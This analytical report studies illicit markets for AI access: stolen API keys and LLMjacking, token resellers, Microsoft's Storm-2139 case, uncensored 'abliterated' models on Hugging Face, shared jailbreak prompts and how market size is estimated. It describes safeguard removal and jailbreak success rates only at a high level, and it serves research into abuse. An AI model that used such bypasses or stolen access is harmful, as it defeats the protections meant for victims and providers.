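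Victims' losses reflect the official price of the access that thieves used, not what the thieves earned from it. Sugue reports that Google's investigators found charges above $100,000 in a single day. Okta describes a software architect with a $25,000 bill and an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits to one stolen key. At a 97 per cent discount, the highest that Google has reported, $1 million of use would bring the sellers $30,000.

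### What 35,000 sessions counted

Cohen and Fogel, of the security company Pillar Security, set up a decoy that looked like a company's unprotected AI system but had no real customers. Between December 2025 and January 2026 it recorded about 35,000 attack sessions, each an attempt by an outsider, often an automated program, to explore or use the system. One program that came back every hour for 36 days would produce 864 sessions, so the total does not show how many attackers, stolen servers or sales there were.

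Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to three groups, and not all of the sessions came from the operation they named Bizarre Bazaar. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for connections between AI systems and companies' internal files and databases. They had not confirmed any link between that campaign and Bizarre Bazaar. They give the period as 40 days, but their average of 972 sessions a day implies 36.

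The investigation found that computers tied to an online marketplace tested exposed servers, typically two to eight hours after someone had scanned for them. The marketplace advertised models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the official price, and the operator's alias appeared in the greeting on its administration page. This is fairly good evidence that the people testing servers also ran the marketplace.

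It is weaker evidence of what the shop was selling. Many exposed servers of this kind run open-weight models, which could not supply customers with Claude or GPT. The operator may have found keys for commercial models on other servers, bought them, or opened trial accounts.

Morin (2026), writing for Sysdig in *LLMjacking*, cites Bizarre Bazaar as confirmation that LLMjacking has become an "industrialized" marketplace. Two security companies have now reached this conclusion, but they rely largely on the same investigation. Cohen and Fogel call Bizarre Bazaar the first operation of its kind to be traced to a named seller. But Sysdig had already described commercial resale in 2024, and Microsoft sued a group of resellers that December.

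### Cheap access without theft

In July 2026 Lenhard published an investigation of resellers, mainly Chinese, that he calls relays and developers in China call "transfer stations". skybrian quotes it at length in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. In a summary with the same title, Willison (2026) identifies a Chinese-language forum thread as the main source. Such a thread is useful for learning which methods people use, but not for judging how common each one is.

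Qian, who drew on public discussions and informal conversations, describes many of the same methods. This agreement is reassuring, though both accounts may be repeating what the same community believes about itself. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that some of Qian's claims have not been independently verified.

The table separates the sources of access that Lenhard and Qian describe. Only the first row is LLMjacking.

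| How the reseller gets access | Who bears the cost | What is likely to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and accounts, or unprotected company systems | The victim | The victim notices the bill, or the provider detects the abuse |
| Accounts opened with stolen cards, or payments that the seller later reverses | The cardholder, a bank or the AI provider | The payment fails |
| Free trials opened in bulk | The AI provider | The credit runs out, or the provider closes the accounts |
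| Unused credits from start-ups and other customers | Often the AI provider, which gave the credits away | The credit runs out or expires |
| One subscription divided among several people | The AI provider, if they use more than the price covers | The subscription reaches its limit, or the provider bans it |
| A fully paid account used from a blocked country | Nobody | The provider enforces its regional limits |

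Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen cards. Unit 42 argues that reselling tokens at a discount makes no sense for someone who paid full price, and that many operators therefore turn to stolen credentials. But resellers can avoid paying full price in several ways without stealing. Qian notes that a $200 subscription can provide far more use than $200 spent on the API, so a reseller can divide it up and still make a profit.

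The form of an offer may reveal more than its discount about who pays for the access. Sellers who divide a subscription have to ration it, as those Qian describes do by the hour, which makes an unlimited plan harder to support. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes the $60 unlimited plan it found runs on stolen keys. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes bundles with a fixed number of requests, each of which can use any number of tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers bill). A seller who paid for each token would lose money on heavy users, so these offers suggest that somebody else is paying, though they do not show whether that is a robbed company or a provider with a generous free trial.

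A very large bill can wrongly suggest that stolen access was resold. Lenhard tracks attackers who flood a service with requests only to run up its owner's bill. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. That rate, more than 1,600 requests a second, could come from a busy reseller's many customers or from a single program with no customers.

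### How steep are the discounts?

Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told the Financial Times that Google's researchers had found criminal markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 per cent off. The newspaper published the interview on 26 September 2026, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At the maximum discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Most of the other offers that investigators describe have smaller discounts.

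| Offer | Discount from the official price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to OpenAI and Claude models offered to a start-up founder | 40 to 50 per cent | Lenhard |
| The Bizarre Bazaar marketplace | 40 to 60 per cent | Cohen and Fogel |
| Chinese resellers | Usually 70 to 90 per cent | Qian |
| Input to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, from one reseller | 95 per cent | Pogorelec |
| Access on criminal markets | Up to 97 per cent | IT之家 |
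| One package on a Chinese comparison site | About 98 per cent | skybrian |

Lenhard's article gives the package's rate as $0.13 per dollar of credit, but it seems to have left the price in yuan. The package was advertised as $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which is about two US cents per dollar of credit.

Customers may save less than even the corrected discount. Resellers often sell their own credits, and customers depend on the reseller's count of how many each request uses. Qian found complaints about inflated counts. Someone who pays 10 per cent of the official rate but is charged for three times as many tokens saves 70 per cent instead of 90. When a reseller moves a customer between accounts, the customer can also lose the stored context that providers bill at a lower rate, and so pay the full rate for the same text again.

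The GLM discount may be legitimate, because anyone can run an open-weight model, and a company with cheap computers can charge less than the developer does.

Several Chinese developers offered Qian another explanation. They said resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit by selling records of the customers' prompts and the answers. Qian could not verify how widespread this is. If it is common, a reseller could sell genuine access below cost for a long time, and a price that looks too low to last would be a less reliable warning of an exit scam.

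### A warranty instead of escrow

Hultquist also described sellers who offer "guaranteed access". If the provider bans the first account, the customer gets new credentials at no extra charge. 龙 says this makes the illicit trade run more steadily.

The promise covers a login that works at delivery but fails a few days later, a risk that ordinary escrow leaves with the buyer. A guarantee also avoids the middleman's fee and the risk that the middleman steals the money. It could therefore replace escrow for cheap access, but it is unclear from the accounts of the interview whether these sellers refuse escrow or how often they keep their promise.

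A dishonest seller can also promise replacements, so a guarantee is useful only if the seller will have a reason to honor it. Suppose a replacement costs the seller $5 and a customer who renews brings $15 in profit next month. Looking only one month ahead, the seller gains by replacing the account if the chance of renewal is above one in three. If the customer has already paid for a year, the next renewal may be months away, and the seller has much less reason to help. A guarantee is therefore worth more on a monthly plan than on a yearly one, even though the yearly customer needs it more.

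Replacement guarantees work best when accounts fail one at a time. If a seller has 1,000 customers and 1 per cent of them lose their accounts on a typical day, replacing those accounts at $5 each costs $50 a day. If the provider learns to recognise the seller's accounts and bans 800 at once, replacing them costs $4,000, and the seller may have no working accounts left to hand out.

A large reseller can reduce this risk by using several kinds of supply. Qian reports that when a provider suspends one reseller, operators can set up a replacement within hours because the account suppliers keep operating. Someone who sells single logins probably has no backup supply.

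The replacement guarantee also attracts people who expect to be banned. A programmer might never need a replacement, while someone making harmful requests might need four a month, which would cost the seller $20. If both pay the same price, the programmer subsidises the abuser. Sellers can check that an account has stopped working, since they usually still have the password, but they can't easily tell why the provider closed it. They may limit the number of replacements, which would make the offer less useful to the customers most likely to do harm.

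Nobody but the seller backs an AI seller's own guarantee, whereas some criminal markets have a third party back the seller's promises. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) describes research by the security company Recorded Future on a group that sells phishing and money-laundering services through Telegram guarantee markets. These markets allow a vendor to use only one of them at a time, and the group followed this rule, leaving one market before it opened on another around May 2026. The rule gives a market more power over its vendors because an expelled vendor has no second shop already running.

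### Price rankings and model tests

Chinese resellers compete in public, and customers can compare them in ways that older criminal markets didn't allow. Qian describes community lists that rank resellers by current price and by how reliably they stay online. Lenhard found price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes, which pay people for bringing in customers. The ten busiest resellers he tracked together received 3.6 million visits a month. This traffic shows that they are well known, but it doesn't measure how many customers they have, because one person who checks a balance every day makes about 30 visits a month.

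Automatic measurements avoid some of the faults of ratings on drug markets. Resellers cannot intimidate a computer that records outages, and customers do not have to remember to leave reviews. The weakness is that price and reliability are the easy things to measure. When customers choose from a list sorted by price, a reseller can rise to the top by secretly switching to a cheaper model and lowering its price.

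Sites that test whether resellers supply the right model could correct this, and the mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found show why customers want them. But a few tests can miss occasional cheating. If a reseller sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, a tester who sends five requests has a 59 per cent chance of missing it, even if the test always recognises the substitute. With 30 requests, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. A reseller could also pass the test and switch models later.

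Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, describes resellers that supply genuine models until they have many prepaid customers, then gradually switch to cheaper models and disappear. It is unclear how common this is, but a site that tests a reseller once and displays the result for months would make it easier.

A comparison site that earns a commission on each sale may also favor the resellers that pay the highest rate. A cryptomarket operator takes a share of each sale too but, unlike a comparison site, has to deal with buyers' complaints.

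One directory holds a daily lottery for API keys and tries to prove that the draw is fair. It publishes the list of entries beforehand, then picks the winners using a number it cannot choose, taken from the latest Bitcoin block. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which makes the draw hard to rig, but the method does not show where the keys came from or how long they will work.

Security companies' summaries of tests also need checking. SOCRadar says resellers swapped models in nearly half of all calls across 17 services. The figure appears to come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran their identity checks on only three of the 17 services and did not measure how often each service swapped models between calls.

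### Payment companies as referees

The Bizarre Bazaar marketplace accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, and most Chinese resellers take WeChat Pay or Alipay. Established payment and shopping platforms can give customers some of the protection that criminals otherwise have to build themselves. PayPal lets buyers dispute a payment, and Taobao normally holds the buyer's money in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery. A direct transfer to a reseller lacks that protection, but the payment account may be traceable to a real person.

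This protection is limited because a customer who complains has to explain the purchase, and the payment company may not sympathise with someone who bought access that breaks a provider's rules. The protection also works much better when a login never arrives than when a model seems less capable than it should be.

Buyers can also cheat sellers by using the service and then cancelling the payment. Lenhard lists the same tactic among the ways that resellers cheat AI providers. A seller who insists on cryptocurrency may therefore be planning to defraud buyers, or may have lost money to cancelled payments before.

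Customers also differ in how they pay. A programmer who wants cheaper tokens has little reason to avoid Alipay, but someone planning a crime would not want their name on the payment. By avoiding Alipay, the customers with the most to hide tend to give up the best protection against fraud. Payment companies could close resellers' accounts, which would push the trade towards cryptocurrency and probably deter many ordinary customers.

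### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Few investigations have reached the people inside a reselling operation. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members used customers' credentials found in public sources to enter AI services. They altered what the services would do and resold the access with detailed instructions. Users made sexual images with it, including nonconsensual images of celebrities.

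Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. Customers received stolen access and a way around the model's safeguards together, so they did not have to find a jailbreak or judge whether one worked.

The roles may have overlapped more than this suggests. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that one defendant, whom the company elsewhere lists as a provider, controlled a website, the code for a tool and stolen keys.

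The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. After the filings became public in January 2025, members guessed at one another's identities, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame their own associates. One writer described a service with more than 3,500 users and accused its operators of stealing keys and falsely claiming that they were donated. The figure is unverified, and someone trying to shift blame has a reason to exaggerate. If the operators did lie about donations, some customers may not have known that their access was stolen.

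Microsoft says that this reaction shows a powerful deterrent effect. The lawsuit clearly damaged trust among the members. Each had learned things about the others that they could offer to a lawyer, and a good trading record does not protect against that. The members' quarrels are not evidence of whether their customers stopped buying access or found another provider. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

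### Tools that need the buyer's own keys

In October 2026, the security company Bitsight reported an autonomous hacking tool. Pogorelec explains that its seller hosts no model. Instead, the buyer provides stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, sets a spending limit and gives the tool a list of targets.

Under this arrangement, the tool's seller doesn't need to guarantee replacement keys. If a key stops working, the buyer has to find another, and the tool's reputation need not suffer. The buyer has to trust two sellers instead of one, but can tell which of them has failed. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for use in such tools.

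It is unclear whether the tool works. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but the numbers came from the seller's own control panel and Bitsight could not verify them. A "finding" may also be anything from a serious weakness to an outdated program.

The report's best-known statistic is a 67 per cent rise in mentions of AI agents and two related technical subjects on 16 forums between February and August 2026. General discussion of AI on those forums grew by 45 per cent, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49 per cent, a fall that Bitsight thinks partly reflects police action and moves to closed channels. None of these percentages measures stolen keys or the number of people who bought access.

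### What buyers want

Buyers need different things from a reseller depending on why they use one. Lenhard identified three main reasons: cheap tokens, access from a blocked country, and distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). Some buyers also want to commit crimes without the provider knowing who they are.

People who want cheap tokens can compare prices, start with a small balance and leave if the answers get worse. Many could also go back to the official service, which limits how badly a reseller can treat them. Qian's examples of these buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and Unit 42 says many customers are developers looking for inexpensive access.

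People in a blocked country lack that alternative. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. In April 2026 it began asking some users for an identity document and a live photograph. Each new check makes an account harder to get without help, which gives customers another reason to use a specialist. According to Qian, some suppliers now recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. Customers in blocked countries may therefore tolerate higher prices or worse service.

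Kirk found mass sign-ups that used disposable addresses and popular Chinese email services, and thinks users in China are very probably getting around the restrictions. The email addresses are better evidence about who opened the accounts than about the eventual customers, who could be anywhere.

Distillation takes an enormous number of requests, so a few buyers can account for a lot of activity. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A count of fraudulent accounts could therefore greatly overstate the number of people behind them.

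Resold access appeals to someone planning a crime because the provider sees the reseller's account instead of the customer's. Qian points out that this weakens systems that look for patterns of misuse across accounts, because one person's requests may be spread over many accounts and mixed with other people's. Banning an account then doesn't stop the person who misused it.

But the reseller can read the customer's requests, and its records may leak. Pogorelec reports that a breach of WormGPT in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of roughly 19,000 users. Resellers also may not want criminal customers. One person's harmful requests can make a reseller lose an account that serves many programmers, so a reseller that earns most of its money from programmers has some reason to turn that person away.

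## Counts of free models and shared prompts

A customer who does not want a reseller reading their requests can download an uncensored model and run it privately for free. Thousands are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and people swap jailbreak prompts on public discussion sites. This free supply limits what sellers can charge. Some of these models have been downloaded millions of times, but most of those downloads probably have nothing to do with crime.

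### What the largest count includes

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* looks for uncensored models on Hugging Face, which hosts about 700,000 models, far too many to test. By July 2025 the researchers had collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual). They then built a graph linking each model to the models and training data used to make it. A model made from an uncensored model and a collection of harmful text is probably uncensored too, even if its creator doesn't describe it that way. The researchers trained a program on 2,436 models and 171 sets of training data whose status they already knew, and it classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored. That share, about two-thirds, doesn't apply to Hugging Face as a whole, because the researchers had searched for suspicious models.

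To check the labels, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models. These models refused 31 per cent of the requests on average, while 22 models that the program had classed as censored refused 77 per cent. The 84 models refused requests about malware (11 per cent) and fraud (21 per cent) less often. The label is therefore informative, but an "uncensored" model still refuses some requests. The sample was also less random than the paper suggests, because only 48 of the 84 seem to have been picked at random. The other 36 were the models from which people had made those 48.

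The definition of "uncensored" is a bigger problem than the errors. Twenty-five of the models had over a million downloads each, and the most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million. Mistral released it without moderation as a general base model for developers to build on, and it counts as uncensored because it never had any refusals to remove. The download total counts a programmer building a customer-service chatbot the same way as a fraudster.

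The published average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million downloads in total. Seven general models, three from Mistral and four from the research group EleutherAI, account for about 73 million of these, or 40 per cent. Criminals can still use general models. The self-described developers of a well-known criminal chatbot said they had used one of the seven, GPT-J 6B.

About 92 per cent of the 11,598 models had no more than 10,000 downloads, and three-quarters were compressed copies of other models. About 30 per cent of the model descriptions mentioned erotic role-play, and fewer than 4 per cent mentioned offensive cybersecurity.

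### Newer counts

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" or "roleplay". Together they had about 43 million downloads, compared with 38 million for a single ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The total is much lower than 179 million, probably largely because the search left out general base models. In a test, 20 modified models chosen to cover the main types complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19 per cent for five ordinary models.

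*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, gives a stricter count, which includes only models from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. It lists 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. An AI model sorted the candidates and nobody checked the results, so the error rate is unknown.

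News reports count free models by the labels that creators give them. The most common label is "abliterated", which means that someone has edited a model's parameters to suppress its refusals. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 models with this label, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reported more than 6,500 across three labels for July.

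| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including base models and copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with suspicious keywords | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | Deliberately altered originals, without copies | 3,471 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
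| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |

The counts do not form a trend because each uses a different definition. The best evidence of growth comes from within a single study. Garcia and colleagues found that creators published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool that automates the work came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards. This shows that the models have become easier to make, but not that more people are using them.

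The counts can also miss models that criminals could use. GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has safeguards, so a search for uncensored models would not find the original. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple methods. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but if they are right, a criminal may hardly need a modified version.

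Hugging Face's download counts don't show how many people use a model. A company whose software downloads a model onto 50 newly rented computers a day would add over 18,000 downloads a year, but one person could download a model once and use it to run a service for thousands of customers. People can also get the files elsewhere. A third of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* were available on at least one of five other sites.

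### Applications and forum listings

Counts of products built on free models come somewhat closer to measuring actual use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* looked for websites that advertised uncensored chat and identified the underlying models for 65 of them. Of those 65, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Thirty-seven of those 52 offered erotic role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 70 per cent charged for access, even though the underlying models were often free.

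They also found 229 applications on GitHub, where programmers share code. After reading them, they judged most to be harmless and 14 (6 per cent) to be malicious, all for erotic role-play or stories. Garcia and colleagues later found 1,643 such applications and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious. Their category was broader, since it included any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, and only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. Few of the 1,643 seem to have attracted much attention, as they averaged about seven stars each, GitHub's version of a bookmark, for a total of about 11,600.

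A search of three criminal forums for the names of uncensored models found only 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced members explained how to build a free alternative to products such as WormGPT. Sellers who hid the name of their model would not appear in this search, so the low count is weak evidence that the trade is small. The 12 free guides are better evidence of the competition sellers face.

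### Sharing jailbreaks

People began sharing jailbreaks within six weeks of ChatGPT's release. *Do Anything Now* (2023), now mainly of historical interest, traced how the prompts spread. Most appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because Discord members had asked one another not to post them publicly. Theory predicts this kind of secrecy for a good that loses its value once the provider notices it.

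*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites earlier research that identified 131 "jailbreak communities", which are families of similar prompts, not groups of people.

One free site, which ran from early 2023 to 2024, ranked jailbreaks by votes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how users voted for prompts that worked and against those that failed, and could change their votes at any time. This reputation system had no sellers or payments. Its weakness was that old votes stayed in the total. For example, if a prompt collected 1,000 votes in favor and then stopped working, it would still have a net score of 700 after 300 other users voted against it, far ahead of a new, working prompt with 50 votes.

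Finding a free prompt that works can also take many attempts. In *PrompTrend* (2025), prompts from Discord succeeded in 2.8 per cent of tests, those from Reddit in 2.1 per cent and those from GitHub in 1.3 per cent. If each prompt had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of working, a user would need to try about 36 on average to find one that did. Sellers can therefore charge for finding and testing jailbreaks even when the prompts are free, but most jailbreaks soon stop working, so sellers must keep finding and testing new ones.

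Many people who use jailbreaks are not looking for anything harmful. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of roughly 900 chatbot users, about a quarter of whom had tried a jailbreak. Respondents could give more than one reason, and 129 had done it to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get specific information. Someone who wanted help with a crime might not admit it, but these answers are a good reason not to treat visits to a jailbreak page as attempted crimes.

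### How free models affect prices

A free alternative limits the price of a paid service to roughly what the customer saves by not setting up the free one. Suppose a beginner values an unrestricted chatbot at $100, and setting up a free model would take $30 worth of time and trouble. The beginner would pay at most $30 for a ready-made service. If one seller in five is a ripper, the limit falls to $24, because one time in five the beginner would pay and still have to set up the free model. At the same risk but without the free alternative, the limit would be $80.

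Lower prices also give sellers less reason to be honest. If serving a customer costs $15 a month, then by Klein and Leffler's argument the seller's threshold for staying honest rises from 0.19 at a price of $80 to 0.63 at $24. Free models may therefore make the remaining paid services less trustworthy as well as cheaper.

The limit applies only to customers who know about the free models. Some evidently do not, since sellers have asked $60 to $700 for disguised ordinary models. Free models also compete less directly with resold access to Claude or ChatGPT, because the best commercial models are more capable. But that advantage is small. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag of open-weight models at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put it at several months.

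### What is left to sell

Computing power is the most obvious thing people still need to buy. The most common uncensored models in Sokhansanj's data have about 8 billion parameters and fit on a good home graphics card with 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, about nine times what a 24-gigabyte card has. Its files are free, but few people can run it at home.

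Companies now sell this service openly. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes a start-up that removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 and offers the result to developers who find ordinary models too cautious. The company says its models still will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Mills (2026) gives the price in the title, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*. Garcia and colleagues found another company charging $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored model. At that rate, BadGPT's former monthly price of $120 would buy 600 million input tokens, with output charged separately.

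Hosting of this kind seems to have grown quickly. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. A year later, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertised several modified models, some from more than one host. Customers can compare prices, and the service switches to another host when one fails, much as resellers of stolen keys replace accounts that stop working.

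A criminal seller may still offer anonymity, since a company that operates openly might keep records or cooperate with the police. The start-up promises on its page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, not to retain customers' data by default, but buyers would find that promise as hard to check as a criminal seller's.

It is harder to charge for help when the busiest account for compressed copies of models takes public requests. Garcia and colleagues counted about 3,000 discussions on that account's request pages.

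### Trust without payment

A publisher who gives a model away cannot cheat users out of a payment, although they could hide malicious code in the file. Nobody can secretly replace the file once a user has downloaded it, and anyone with suitable hardware can test it and publish the results. One creator told users that a modified GLM-5.3 refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, according to Stokel-Walker. Users can check such a figure themselves, unlike most claims about a hosted model.

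Users who do not test models themselves can go by download counts, likes and the publisher's name. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 of the 1,303 accounts received about 86 per cent of the downloads, which Sokhansanj attributes partly to users' preference for established names. These accounts also had about five times as many downloads per repository as the others. But Sokhansanj chose the 20 accounts by their downloads, so high figures are expected, and these accounts' models may also be better. Download counts are a weaker signal than buyers' ratings because they include people who were disappointed by a model and deleted it.

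A platform can erase an account's reputation by deleting the account. Hugging Face bans models designed for break-ins or malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily designed for either. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks, while other unrestricted models by the same creator stayed up.

Removing an original model often leaves copies behind. Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original and argue that the copies make the supply very hard to remove. But the copies are unevenly distributed. One creator's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than a fifth of the total, so many less popular models may have none.

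### Legitimate uses

People who defend computer systems need to write attacks to test those systems, and ordinary models may refuse to help. Fasano and colleagues warn about GLM-5.3 but also say its abilities can benefit defenders. Companies that moderate websites can use an uncensored model to produce examples of abuse for training their filters, and police may use one to simulate terrorist attacks. The *Singapore Consensus* says open-weight models also make safety research easier and spread power more widely. Other users want erotic fiction, answers to medical questions, or a chatbot that does not refuse harmless requests.

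The developer of the free removal tool told NPR that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed adds to the risk.

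Neither side has good data on what people do with the models, because only the user can see requests that stay on a private computer. The evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. NPR cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to plan an attack, and a forum member who recommended the removal tool to someone who wanted to make scam calls.

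## Estimating how many people the trade reaches

Goods that people pay for leave more evidence than free ones, including advertisements, reviews and payments. Researchers have used such records to estimate the size of drug markets. For AI goods, the most important number is the trade's reach, meaning how many people obtain a working product through these channels and use it to cause harm.

### From advertisement to harm

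Estimating reach involves five counts: advertisements, real products, paying buyers, buyers whose product works, and buyers who do harm with it. Suppose researchers find 100 advertisements. Some sellers advertise one product in several places and others have nothing to sell, so there are 30 real products. If each has 40 buyers, 1,200 people pay. If half of them get a product that works, and one in ten of those does harm with it, 60 people do harm. With 400 buyers per product, that number would be 600, even though researchers would see the same 100 advertisements.

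In work from 2023, Lin and colleagues found 25 advertisements and 14 products. They paid for ten products and received seven, though quality varied widely. The number of buyers is known only from a few leaks and payment addresses.

Nobody has measured how many buyers succeed with what they bought. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum member who guessed that if 5,000 people there copied a scheme for making money from an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. This is one person's opinion, and a scheme that makes no money can still hurt people. But if most buyers give up or fail, even an exact count of customers would greatly overstate the harm.

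Errors also multiply across the four steps between these counts. If the estimate for each step is typically wrong by a factor of two, the final figure is typically wrong by a factor of about four when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 when they all run in the same direction.

### Turning reviews into sales

Researchers usually estimate sales on a cryptomarket by counting reviews. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, refined a method that one of them had first used on Silk Road. They copied the pages of 35 markets a total of 1,908 times and analysed 16 of them in detail.

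First, they removed duplicates. If a listing has 40 reviews on Monday and the same 40 plus three new ones on Thursday, it has had 43 reviews, not 83. Next, they worked out when each buyer had left the review, usually to within a day. Finally, they counted each review as the sale of one item, using the listing's price from the nearest date for which they had one.

A seller who runs out of a product may set an absurdly high price instead of deleting the listing, because deleting it would also delete its reviews. Some of these "holding prices" exceed a million dollars, so counting one as a real sale could ruin the estimate. Soska and Christin discarded prices of zero or above $10,000, then any price more than five times the listing's median or less than a quarter of it.

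Counting reviews is slow, but estimating sales from the number of listings can be badly misleading. On Evolution, average daily sales per listing fell from $85.14 in early July 2014 to $19.42 by September, as new sellers arrived. Multiplying September's listings by July's average would have overestimated September's sales more than fourfold.

Soska and Christin could check a few of their results against other evidence. The ledger on the Silk Road operator's laptop implied commissions of about $1.2 million a year during the period of the earlier study, which had estimated $1.1 million. A leaked page for one seller on Agora showed sales of $3,460 in one day, and their estimate was $3,408.

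These are impressive matches, but both markets required customers to leave feedback. AlphaBay did not, so Soska and Christin made no sales estimate for it, even though it was growing quickly.

### Checking against a seized database

The police takeover of Hansa in 2017 allowed a much more thorough test. Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement by Proxy*, had copied Hansa's public pages 14 times since late 2015. They estimated the market's total revenue from these copies and compared their estimate with the database Dutch police had seized.

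The copies gave an estimate of $13.1 million for Hansa's revenue. Using every review in the database raised the estimate to $27.4 million, but the actual revenue was about $50.1 million, nearly four times the first estimate. The researchers could separate the sources of error for March 2017, when the records were especially good.

| What the calculation included | Revenue in March 2017 |
|---|---|
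| Reviews on the pages that the researchers had copied | $1.18 million |
| Every review in the database | $2.55 million |
| Every order, assuming one item per order | $3.36 million |
| Every order, with the actual number of items | $3.71 million |
| Every order, including shipping | $3.85 million |

All the errors made the market look smaller than it was. About half the shortfall came from reviews the researchers had not copied, and another 30 per cent from orders that nobody had reviewed.

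The missing listings also had a higher median price, about $66 compared with $30 for the listings in the copies. The copies included about 77 per cent of the listings for digital goods but only about 35 per cent of those for cannabis. If this pattern holds elsewhere, missing pages may be a smaller problem for AI goods than for drugs, though missing reviews may be a larger one.

Many studies copy a market only once or twice. In simulations modelled on Hansa, even when copying ran at one page a second, a single copy typically captured 14 per cent of everything that ever appeared on the market, and two copies captured 31 per cent. A single copy can give a reasonable picture of what is for sale that week, but it is a poor basis for estimating total sales.

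Researchers can estimate how much they have missed with a method biologists use to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one copy of a market contains 600 reviews, a second contains 500 from the same period, and 300 appear in both, the estimated total is 600 × 500 / 300, or 1,000. Soska and Christin used a version of this method to estimate that ten or more copies would capture around 90 per cent of reviews. When Cuevas and colleagues tested the same version on simulated listings, its average error was between 46 and 60 per cent. Other versions were more accurate, with errors as low as 8 per cent when each copy was fairly complete.

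Hansa's correction, which multiplies an estimate based on reviews by four, does not suit every market. The estimate of Silk Road's commissions was only about 8 per cent below the figure implied by the operator's ledger, so multiplying it by four would have made it much worse. Cuevas and colleagues suggest using the correction only for markets with habits similar to Hansa's, where reviews are optional and the site does not routinely delete them. Even then, the correction depends on how often the researchers copied the pages.

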